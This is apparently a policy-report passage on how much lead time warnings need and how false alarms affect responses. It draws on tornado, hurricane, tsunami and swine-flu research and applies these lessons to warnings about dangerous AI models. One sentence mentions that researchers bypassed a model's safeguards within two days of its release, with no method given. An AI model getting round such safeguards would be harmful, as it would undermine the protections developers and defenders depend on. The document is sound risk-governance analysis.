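Legislatures take years to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. That figure slightly overstates the delay for frontier models, because legislators added specific rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations. Measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the delay was two years and eight months.

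California was faster, although its first attempt failed. A state senator introduced a bill on frontier models in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. In September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, which took effect in January 2026, almost two years after the first bill was introduced. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill that year.

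Consultation and compromise take up some of this time, and a law needs more of both than an emergency order does. Parliaments shouldn't be expected to respond to a single model, but the laws they pass affect how quickly officials can respond later, because officials can act within a day only if they already have the power to do so. The Commerce Department could issue its June directive so quickly because Congress had passed export-control laws years before, though Congress had not designed them for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

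## How much lead time is useful

Extra notice protects people only if it lets them finish something they would otherwise have left undone. A family that needs three minutes to reach its basement gains a lot if a tornado warning comes five minutes ahead instead of one, but nothing if it comes 30 minutes ahead instead of 20. A hospital that needs 25 minutes to move patients away from the windows gains nothing from the first change but a lot from the second. The value of lead time therefore rises in steps, each at the point where there is enough time to complete another action, and those points differ for different people.

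### Tornado warnings longer than 15 minutes

*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) uses records of tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002 to estimate how casualties varied with the length of the warning, allowing for other differences between tornadoes. Warnings reduced injuries by over 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time grew to about 15 minutes, but rose again beyond that. Chatwin, a student researcher who reviewed the study in 2024, reads the model as showing that when the lead time exceeds 30 minutes, a tornado with a warning is as deadly as one without.

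One possible reason is that people with time to spare do something risky. In *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons told Live Science that long lead times might encourage dangerous behaviour. Eight of the 23 people killed in a recent outbreak had been in cars, where a tornado is much more dangerous than at home, though he did not know whether they were fleeing. The study had no data on how the people it counted had died. Another possible reason is that a violent tornado that stays on the ground for an hour kills more people and also gives towns far along its path a long warning. A statistical model may not fully separate the effect of the long warning from that of the violent tornado. It is safer to conclude that the benefit levels off at around 15 minutes than that longer warnings cause deaths.

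*A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast* (Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 320 visitors to a weather centre in Oklahoma about how much notice of a tornado they wanted. At the time, warnings came 13 minutes ahead on average, usually after forecasters had detected signs of a tornado. Better computer models might allow warnings an hour or more ahead, before the storm has formed. The visitors preferred about 34 minutes on average. With an hour's notice, they gave taking shelter a lower priority than with 15 minutes, fleeing became slightly more popular, and most said the situation would feel less life-threatening. These are only stated intentions, and fleeing can be sensible for someone in a mobile home who has an hour to reach a solid building.

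A US law from 2017 calls for tornado predictions more than an hour ahead. Forbes' *Why one-hour lead time may be 'too much' for a tornado warning* reported that the average lead time had since fallen to about nine minutes. If Simmons and Sutter are right about where the benefit levels off, raising the average from nine minutes back to 15 would save more lives than raising it from 15 to 60.

### Early or accurate: hurricane evacuations

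Evacuating a coast takes much longer than reaching a basement. The time needed to get everyone out by road is called the clearance time. Florida law sets a target of about 24 hours or less for residents of the Florida Keys, a chain of islands with one main road out. New Orleans plans on about 72 hours for a full evacuation. Hurricane Ida formed about three days before it came ashore in August 2021, and the mayor did not order people inside the city's levees to leave because too little time remained.

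Officials whose areas take longer to evacuate have to decide earlier, using a less accurate forecast. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) measured how far the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts placed a storm's centre from its true position.

| Hours ahead | Average error, 2025 (miles) | Average error, 2020–24 (miles) | Radius containing two-thirds of errors, 2021–25 (miles) |
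|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 38 | 39 | 45 |
| 48 | 61 | 68 | 71 |
| 72 | 98 | 103 | 109 |

Suppose officials evacuate the coast on both sides of the forecast landfall, out to the radius in the last column. A day ahead, they would have to clear about 90 miles of coast. Three days ahead, they would have to clear about 220 miles, and many more of those people would leave for nothing. Even then the centre would fall outside the radius a third of the time. (This is a rough guide, since part of the error concerns when the storm arrives and damaging winds reach well beyond the centre.)

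The National Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive and warnings about 36 hours before. The Florida Keys can wait for the warning to order an evacuation, but New Orleans would have to order a full evacuation a day before the watch. The decision also depends on the storm's strength. In 2025, errors in three-day forecasts of strength were 45% above the previous five-year average, mainly because many storms strengthened very quickly.

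Better forecasts and faster evacuations both reduce the trade-off between deciding early and having an accurate forecast. Forecasters have cut the errors in one- to three-day track forecasts by about 75% over the past couple of decades, so officials can now decide earlier with the same confidence. A city that cut its evacuation time from three days to one could wait for a forecast with less than half the error.

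### How soon others have the same ability

If a developer holds back a dangerous model, defenders have until someone else has the same ability to prepare for it. The easiest such deadline to measure is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards an attacker can remove.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the best publicly available closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap on the day of release matters more to defenders, because attackers get the model then. That gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo, and several earlier flagship models were also two to six months behind at release.

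Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of software tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison of scores done for Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months before. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that result on 23 October, so those closed models date from around the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may not be able to do everything Mythos Preview could, since a combined score can hide a weakness in one skill.

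Defenders may have more time than these figures suggest, because developers hold strong models privately before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They may have less if someone steals a model or if users bypass its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 within two days of its release.

The number of developers who could build such a model also grows. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 a year from now at the slow end of that range, and about 170 at the fast end. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

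### How long protection takes

Restricting a model takes hours, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed, but repairing software takes longer. OpenAI wrote in June that the number of flaws found was overwhelming defenders, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes how more than 250 people repaired the company's own systems, working as urgently as they would during an attack. Its chart of serious flaws marked as fixed covers five full weeks, and the company notes that a flaw could be marked as fixed without independent verification. OpenAI had the best tools and controlled all the code, so a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's patch will probably need longer.

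Biological defences are slower still. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials won approval almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited longer for a dose. Earlier vaccines developed from scratch took far more time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for defenders against Mythos, but that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure need much more lead time. They suggest starting work on protective equipment, surveillance for new pathogens and checks on orders for synthetic DNA before any model makes them urgent.

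| Protective action | Likely duration | Finished before open-weight models catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting or switching off one model | Hours | Yes |
| Fixing serious flaws in one company's own systems | Weeks | Probably |
| Writing and installing patches across thousands of organisations | Weeks to many months | Only in part |
| Developing and distributing a new vaccine | About a year or more | No |
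| Building stockpiles and disease surveillance | Months to years | No |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders may have the advantage. That describes software reasonably well, but the responses in the vaccine and stockpile rows need a warning before any model has the dangerous ability.

### How far below the danger threshold to warn

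A warning threshold is a lower level of ability than the danger threshold, set so that protection is ready in time. The right distance between them depends on how fast models improve and how long the response takes. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months, the ability will grow during the response by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The warning threshold must therefore be the danger threshold divided by that factor, or lower.

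METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a three-month response needs a margin of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, and a 12-month response needs 2^(12/3.6), or about 10.

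| Response time | Margin if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Margin if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 |

Suppose officials decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 200-hour tasks. If the response takes three months, they could wait to issue a warning until models can complete 112-hour tasks. If it takes 12 months, they would have to warn at 20 hours, which public models have already passed.

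Halving the response time reduces the margin to its square root, for instance from 10 to 3.2. The warning can then come at a capability level much closer to the dangerous one, where evaluators can judge the danger better. Slow detection increases the margin needed. If a developer tests every six months, a new ability may go unnoticed for almost that long, so a three-month response can end nearly nine months after the ability appears and require a margin of up to 5.7.

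If the developer can withhold the model, institutions can use the time until others catch up to finish responding. With a 12-month response and a three-month gap, only nine months of the response have to come before the danger threshold, so the margin falls from 10 to 5.7. With a six-month gap, it falls to 3.2. But withholding the model helps only with dangers that require outsiders to have it, so it doesn't help when the model speeds up its own developer's research.

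The last column of the table matters because progress has recently sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which puts progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A margin based on the older rate would be too small now, and one based on today's rate will be too small if progress speeds up again during the response.

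### Weak points in the calculation

The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. An attacker may need only one short exploit, while a week-long task such as tidying a database can be harmless. Danger also depends on defences, since the same model can do less harm once people have installed patches. Officials would have to find out separately how a longer time horizon affects, for example, the number of successful break-ins.

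The growth rate was also measured mostly on software tasks. Epoch AI found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Biological abilities might double more slowly than every 3.6 months, which would make a margin of 10 too cautious, but nobody has measured a comparable growth rate for them.

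Even within software, equal proportional increases in task length don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

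The growth rate is still more reliable than the time horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the margin for a 12-month response between about 8 and 13. The horizons, though, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If officials had set the danger threshold in real working hours, an error that large would use up the whole margin of 1.8 for a three-month response.

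Abilities can also jump between models. In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, whereas steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given 1.6. The jump may be partly noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. Planners can't tell at the time whether a jump is real, so it makes sense to treat the calculated margin as a minimum and add at least the largest recent jump between models.

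### Can a warning come too early?

The simplest argument for warning institutions as early as possible is that they don't have to act at once. A hospital told a year ahead can still wait 11 months, an option it doesn't have if it is told only a week ahead. This is a good argument when the warning is accurate and only defenders hear it.

The first drawback of warning earlier is lower accuracy, as with hurricanes. A margin of 10 means warning about models that are far from dangerous, and some of those warnings will prove unnecessary. Unnecessary warnings also do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that false alarms and lead times affect casualties by about equal amounts.

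A warning about AI, unlike a storm forecast, can also change what it describes, because rivals and attackers can use it. A developer that learns what another company's model can do knows that the capability is achievable, and details of the method help it get there. METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic even though the company redacted such details, so a warning doesn't have to include them. But the conclusion alone may encourage competitors.

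Attackers gain most from details about particular flaws, which they don't get from a general announcement that a model can break into browsers. They can get them from a published patch by comparing the old code with the new, and then attack whoever has not installed it. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately to the maintainer and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. That wait looks riskier now that an open-weight model can arrive 64 days after the closed model it matches, because attackers may use it to find the flaw before the deadline.

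Developers have also tried giving defenders private early access to models. *The Defender's Window*, an August post by OpenAI president Brockman, says that earlier in the year the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies have since released open-weight models that he considers only a few months behind on cyber. Private early access therefore helps only the defenders who receive it and can finish their work within those months.

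The slowest protections are often the safest to announce early. A government that buys masks or pays for disease surveillance reveals almost nothing about how to make a weapon, and the purchases are also useful in a natural epidemic. Details of a software flaw, by contrast, help attackers at once, and the maintainer may need only days or weeks to write the fix. Automated AI research is the hardest case, because news that a company's progress has doubled may push its rivals to go faster, and nobody has yet established which protective action should follow the warning or how long it would take.

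## False alarms and the decision to warn

A warning early enough to be useful will often turn out wrong. Whether it was worth issuing depends on what protection costs, how much harm it prevents and how likely the harm was. Forecasters combine these three factors in the cost-loss rule.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L if the hazard comes. People who protect themselves pay C whatever happens. People who don't will lose L with probability p, so their expected loss is pL. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or

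p > C/L

If C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a flood on 100 occasions and warns each time. If she is well calibrated, meaning that the events she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, about five floods will come. Protecting every time costs 100, and never protecting costs 5 × 20, which is also 100. The costs are therefore equal at the threshold, although about 95 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. At a probability of 10%, about 90 of the warnings are false alarms, but protecting every time still costs 100 while never protecting costs 200.

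A forecaster who warns whenever the chance of a flood is 5% or more will have fewer than 19 false alarms in every 20 warnings, because some of the floods she warns about will be much likelier than that. Still, a high false-alarm ratio is poor evidence of bad forecasting, because a sensible forecaster will have one whenever protection is cheap and the loss is large.

The threshold rises if protection works badly. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. It also rises if false alarms do harm beyond the cost of protection, for instance by making people ignore the next warning. If each false alarm does extra harm F, the rule becomes

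p > (C + F)/(L + F)

With F = 1, the threshold is 2/21, or about 10%. With F = 4, it is 5/24, or about 21%. The larger F is, therefore, the more false alarms should deter officials.

### Misses against false alarms

A warning followed by the hazard is a hit. Officials can get more hits by warning at a lower probability, but they will also issue more false alarms. Suppose a forecaster covers 1,000 days, and floods occur on 40 of them. She gives an 80% chance of flooding on 20 days, 40% on 30 days, 10% on 100 days and far below 1% on the rest. Because she is well calibrated, the four groups of days contain 16, 12, 10 and 2 floods. Protection again costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20.

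| She warns when the chance is at least | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 24 | 4 | 20% | 500 |
| 40% | 28 | 12 | 22 | 44% | 290 |
| 10% | 38 | 2 | 112 | 75% | 190 |
| 0% (every day) | 40 | 0 | 960 | 96% | 1,000 |

Never warning would result in a total loss of 800. In this example, three out of four warnings under the policy with the lowest total loss are false alarms, which is about the same proportion as for actual tornado warnings in the United States.

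Plotting the share of floods that get a warning against the share of dry days that get one produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The first three rows give the points 40% against 0.4%, 70% against 2.3% and 95% against 11.7%. Changing the threshold only moves the forecaster along the curve, so to catch more floods without more false alarms, she needs a better forecast. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that when American forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms, the false-alarm ratio fell from 2012 onwards, but so did the share of tornadoes that got a warning.

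In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied the cost-loss rule to volcanoes. They ran a forecasting model on old seismic records and calculated the savings if officials had acted whenever its output passed a threshold. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the alerts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, because closing hiking trails costs little. This figure is based on a single eruption and assumes that hikers would still have obeyed closures after 40 false alarms.

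The rule needs probabilities that someone has checked against events, as the results for Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, show. Ardid and colleagues assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million, an average of $4 million per miss. C/L is then 12.5%, but the best threshold for the model's output was about 0.89. The output is probably not a calibrated probability, and officials who had acted at 12.5% would have issued far too many alerts.

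### Do people stop responding?

Forecasters have long worried about the cry-wolf effect, in which people who live through many false alarms ignore the next warning. The evidence is mixed, even for a single hazard.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* uses data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and finds more deaths and injuries where a larger share of warnings had been false. When the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Death records don't depend on anyone's memory, but the data don't show who took shelter, and places with many false alarms may have more deaths for reasons the model leaves out.

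In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, to ask what people had done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. Their coefficients imply that a ratio 10 percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

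Those are large effects from a weak sample. Only 11% of the households responded, and 31% of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents. The 804 interviews contain at most 17 different county ratios, so two or three unusual counties could produce the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

Most interviewees had barely noticed the false alarms. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. People's ratings did not predict whether they took action. Interviewees also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

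Lim and colleagues found no harmful effect from false alarms. They surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 south-eastern states in 2016. Respondents put the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and the two were uncorrelated. The true ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the data were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found. A ratio 10 points higher could have reduced the odds of acting by at most 6%, a third of Trainor and colleagues' estimate.

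Surprisingly, the people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. One explanation is that acting on warnings made them more aware of false alarms. Someone who spends an hour in a basement for nothing remembers it, but a person who ignored the warning may not have noticed that it was false.

For hurricanes, the best-known test came from two storms in 1996. South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Bertha and then Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Within two weeks of Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina towns outside shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). They found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. A cry-wolf effect would have reduced evacuation for Fran, but Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden such an effect. Of those who said they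 would stay next time, few blamed the earlier false alarms, and 81% had stayed for both storms.

The officials may still have lost credibility. Dow reports a significant loss, and of the people whose next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. But without a survey from before Bertha, it is hard to know how much credibility the officials had before the storm.

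A laboratory experiment can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if they froze. A decision aid advised them, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Slightly lowering the false-alarm ratio made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and improved their decisions. Because no lives were at stake, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size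 in a tornado.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because they define false alarms differently. The official false alarm ratio and the ratio people perceive are almost unrelated, so findings about one are weak evidence about the other. The official count is also strict, and *False alarms and close calls* argues that it misstates how many alarms are really false. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as false, but a resident who saw the damage would probably call it a near miss.

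The studies also measured different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked people about an event from a few weeks before, and Lim and colleagues relied on older memories. Stated intentions are the weakest evidence, because people tend to describe themselves favorably. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning.

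False alarms could also change people's behaviour without their noticing. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites experiments in which people judged rare events less likely when they had experienced a series of trials than when they had read the odds. Someone who has heard 20 sirens and seen no tornado may react more slowly to the next siren, yet still say that false alarms are rare. That would fit both the higher casualties and the absence of complaints in surveys.

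Research outside meteorology hasn't settled whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a recent study of collision alarms in cars, cites simulator studies in which drivers ignored alarms that were often false and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference.

The effect is probably real and modest, but the best threshold depends heavily on its size. In the flood example, lowering the threshold from 40% to 10% raises the hits from 28 to 38 and the false-alarm ratio by 31 points. Suppose 80% of people respond at the higher threshold, so that the average resident is protected in 22 floods. If Lim and colleagues are right, the response stays at 80% and the lower threshold protects that resident in 30 floods. On the estimate by Trainor and colleagues for any protective action, the response falls to 68% and the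 resident is protected in 26 floods. On their estimate for sheltering, the response falls to about 47% and the resident is protected in only 18, fewer than at the higher threshold. The lower threshold therefore does better on two of the three estimates, and the third comes from the weak sample of 17 counties.

### What three false alarms cost

On 7 May 1986, a magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Alaska led officials to evacuate the coasts of Hawaii. Traffic jammed in Honolulu, and the waves that arrived were too small to do damage. By the usual estimate, the evacuation cost the state's economy over $30 million, or nearly $90 million in today's money.

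The decision was probably still reasonable. A tsunami in 1960 had killed 61 people in the Hawaiian town of Hilo. Ardid and colleagues quote an American benchmark of $12.5 million for each death prevented, which would value preventing the same number of deaths at about $760 million. On that basis, officials should evacuate if the chance of such a wave is above about 12%, even if most evacuations turn out to be unnecessary. Better information later reduced false alarms. In November 2003, deep-ocean sensors showed that another Alaskan tsunami was small, and forecasters cancelled the warning in time to spare Hawaii an evacuation that would have cost an estimated $68 million.

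The swine flu campaign of 1976 did more harm. In February that year, a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October. By then the virus had not appeared outside the base, and it never did. The government stopped the campaign in December because some of the roughly 45 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 cases.

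Making the vaccine was easier to justify than giving it to people. Officials could have stockpiled it and waited to use it until the virus spread, as some advisers had suggested in the spring. A stockpile would have cost money but hurt nobody. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision and for not setting a point at which to reconsider.

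In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast. The tsunami alerts that followed were right in some places and false in others. Waves several metres high flooded the nearby port of Severo-Kurilsk after residents had moved to high ground. Japan told about two million people to evacuate and forecast waves of up to 3 metres, but the highest measured about 1.3 metres. Chile moved about 1.4 million people away from its coast and had no serious damage. Evacuating also carried a risk. In Japan, a woman died when her car went off a cliff as she was driving to safety.

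Few people in any of these countries called for an end to tsunami warnings. Residents of Chile and Japan remembered the tsunamis of 2010 and 2011, and the authorities could point to an earthquake that nobody disputed. Someone warning about an AI model can point to neither a disaster that the public remembers nor an event that everyone accepts is real.

### Applying the rule to AI

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and nobody has a good way to get one for dangerous AI abilities. Flood forecasters can count past floods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by AI models, points out that people who forecast AI lack resolved forecasts against which to calibrate themselves. The report is discussing predictions of human-level AI, but the same is true of predictions that a given model will enable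 a catastrophe.

A handful of events isn't enough to estimate the chance of harm reliably. If officials issue five warnings and no harm follows, the record is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a chance of harm as high as 45% each time. To rule out a 5% chance, which is enough to justify acting when C = 1 and L = 20, they would need 59 warnings in a row with no harm. Three or four warnings without harm can't support a sceptic's claim that the danger was imaginary, or a developer's claim that the danger was real and the precautions worked.

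The costs and benefits also go to different people. Suppose a developer would bear the whole cost of holding back a model but only a tenth of the loss if the model did harm. For the developer, C = 1 and L = 2, so it has reason to act only if the chance of harm is above 50%, while society would want action above 5%. A government official can have the opposite problem. If she would take the blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the cost of a restriction, her threshold is 0.5%. This may help explain the abrupt withdrawal of two models in June 2026. Because their thresholds can differ so much from society's, neither the developer nor the official should set the threshold alone.

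Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. If defenders patch their software in time and no wave of attacks follows, nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened. Weather services avoid this problem by judging a tornado warning on whether a tornado touched down, regardless of whether anyone was hurt. Evaluators could similarly check later, with better tools, whether the model had the ability they warned about. Someone has to do this check even when the immediate pressure has gone, as it had after Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025.

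### GPT-2, an early case

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. The model wrote more convincing text than earlier ones, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August. Two computer scientists also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

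Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, whose text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. Hobbyists have since trained models of that size for under $1,000. The harms OpenAI described did occur several years later, with much stronger models.

The decision to delay GPT-2's full release is easier to defend. OpenAI did not know in February how people would use the model, and the delay held up other researchers by nine months at most. The company could release the model at any time but could not take it back afterwards. The staged release also gave outside researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. It may have done lasting damage to the credibility of later warnings, since sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company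 says that a model is too dangerous to release. Nobody has measured whether that has made officials slower to respond.

### The case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities advance faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

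There is a good case for waiting. Rules written for a poorly understood danger may address the wrong one, and legislatures seldom repeal laws. Restrictions also take useful tools away from defenders, doctors and scientists, and that loss is certain while the benefit is a guess. The company that issues a warning may gain from it, because calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. Officials have limited attention, and each false alarm uses up some of it.

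The mathematics can favour waiting as well. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, and that a conclusive test will be ready in a month. Acting now costs 1. Officials who wait for the test pay nothing in the nine cases out of ten in which the model is harmless. If it is dangerous, there is a chance q that the harm comes before protection is in place, and otherwise they pay 1 for protection after the test. The expected cost of waiting is

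0.1 × [20q + (1 − q)] = 0.1 × (1 + 19q)

If harm can't come that soon, q is 0 and waiting costs 0.1, a tenth of the cost of acting at once. Waiting costs less than acting at once as long as q is below 9/19, or about 47%. The basic cost-loss rule leaves out the option to wait because it assumes that officials must choose now or never. Waiting a month may therefore be the right decision even though a 10% chance is twice the rule's 5% threshold.

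The argument holds only if the test settles the question and protection can follow quickly. A capability test seldom settles the question when the model fails it, and the risks add up if officials keep waiting for another test after an unclear result. Speed matters because q covers the time that protection takes after the test. The case for waiting is strong for restrictions on a model, because switching one off is quick and waiting adds little risk. It is weak for slow preparations such as a vaccine or a stockpile of masks, where q may be close to 1 if attackers are likely to get a similar model before the preparations are finished.

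The evidence officials are waiting for also matters, because waiting for a better test of the model is very different from waiting for the first serious attack. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Officials can choose responses between silence and a full alarm. Each response has its own cost and prevents its own share of the loss, so each has its own threshold for action. The numbers here are illustrative, with the total loss set at 20.

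| Response to a possibly dangerous model | Cost | Loss prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell government testers privately and test again | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Limit the model to vetted users | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Withdraw the model entirely | 4 | 8 | 50% |

If a single alarm triggered all three steps, officials would spend 5.1 to prevent a loss of 20, so they would wait until the chance of that loss reached about 26%. With graded alerts, they can start acting at 2.5%, and most of their false alarms will cost very little. But people may learn to ignore the lower levels, as some Texans did with routine flood warnings.

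Stating the probability also helps. If officials give a 10% chance of harm and nothing happens, they were not wrong, and after enough such statements anyone can check whether they were well calibrated. This seems to conflict with older advice, quoted in the National Academies review, to state facts about the hazard "authoritatively, confidently, and with certainty", even when some of the content is ambiguous. That advice suits a flash-flood siren better than a message to a bank's security chief, who has the time and ability to weigh a probability. Officials can also give a probability and still sound certain about what to do. In laboratory games, forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of each, while unqualified instructions to act became less effective after false alarms. Officials warning about a model could give a 10% chance that criminals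 will have the same ability within three months, and then say without hedging which software to patch first.

Actions that officials can undo need less evidence than actions they can't. The government could have stockpiled the 1976 swine flu vaccine and later thrown it away, but it could not undo the injections. Similarly, a developer can delay releasing an open-weight model by a month to learn more, but it can't recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Temporary measures often last longer than intended, because an official who lifts one becomes responsible for whatever happens next. An expiry date helps, because an official who wants to keep the restriction then has to make the case for it.

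## Why warned people and institutions do not act at once

People rarely act on a warning straight away, even when it is well timed. Before leaving Oroville, for instance, most households packed or looked for relatives. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to describe what people do during this initiation delay as a series of steps, and a person can get stuck at any of them.

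### From warning to action, step by step

People learn of a danger from what they see, hear or smell, from what others are doing, and from messages. A tornado has an unmistakable roar, and a neighbour loading a car suggests it is time to leave. Radiation gives no such signs, so people depend entirely on messages. Hospitals likewise depend on messages to learn that an AI model is dangerous, because a dangerous model looks the same to them as a harmless one.

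A warning has no effect unless people receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. Before a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, stations broadcast warnings in English and missed the residents who listened to Spanish-language radio. People's attention depends on what they expect, what else they are doing and how intrusive the warning is. Technical terms such as "millirem" can keep them from understanding it.

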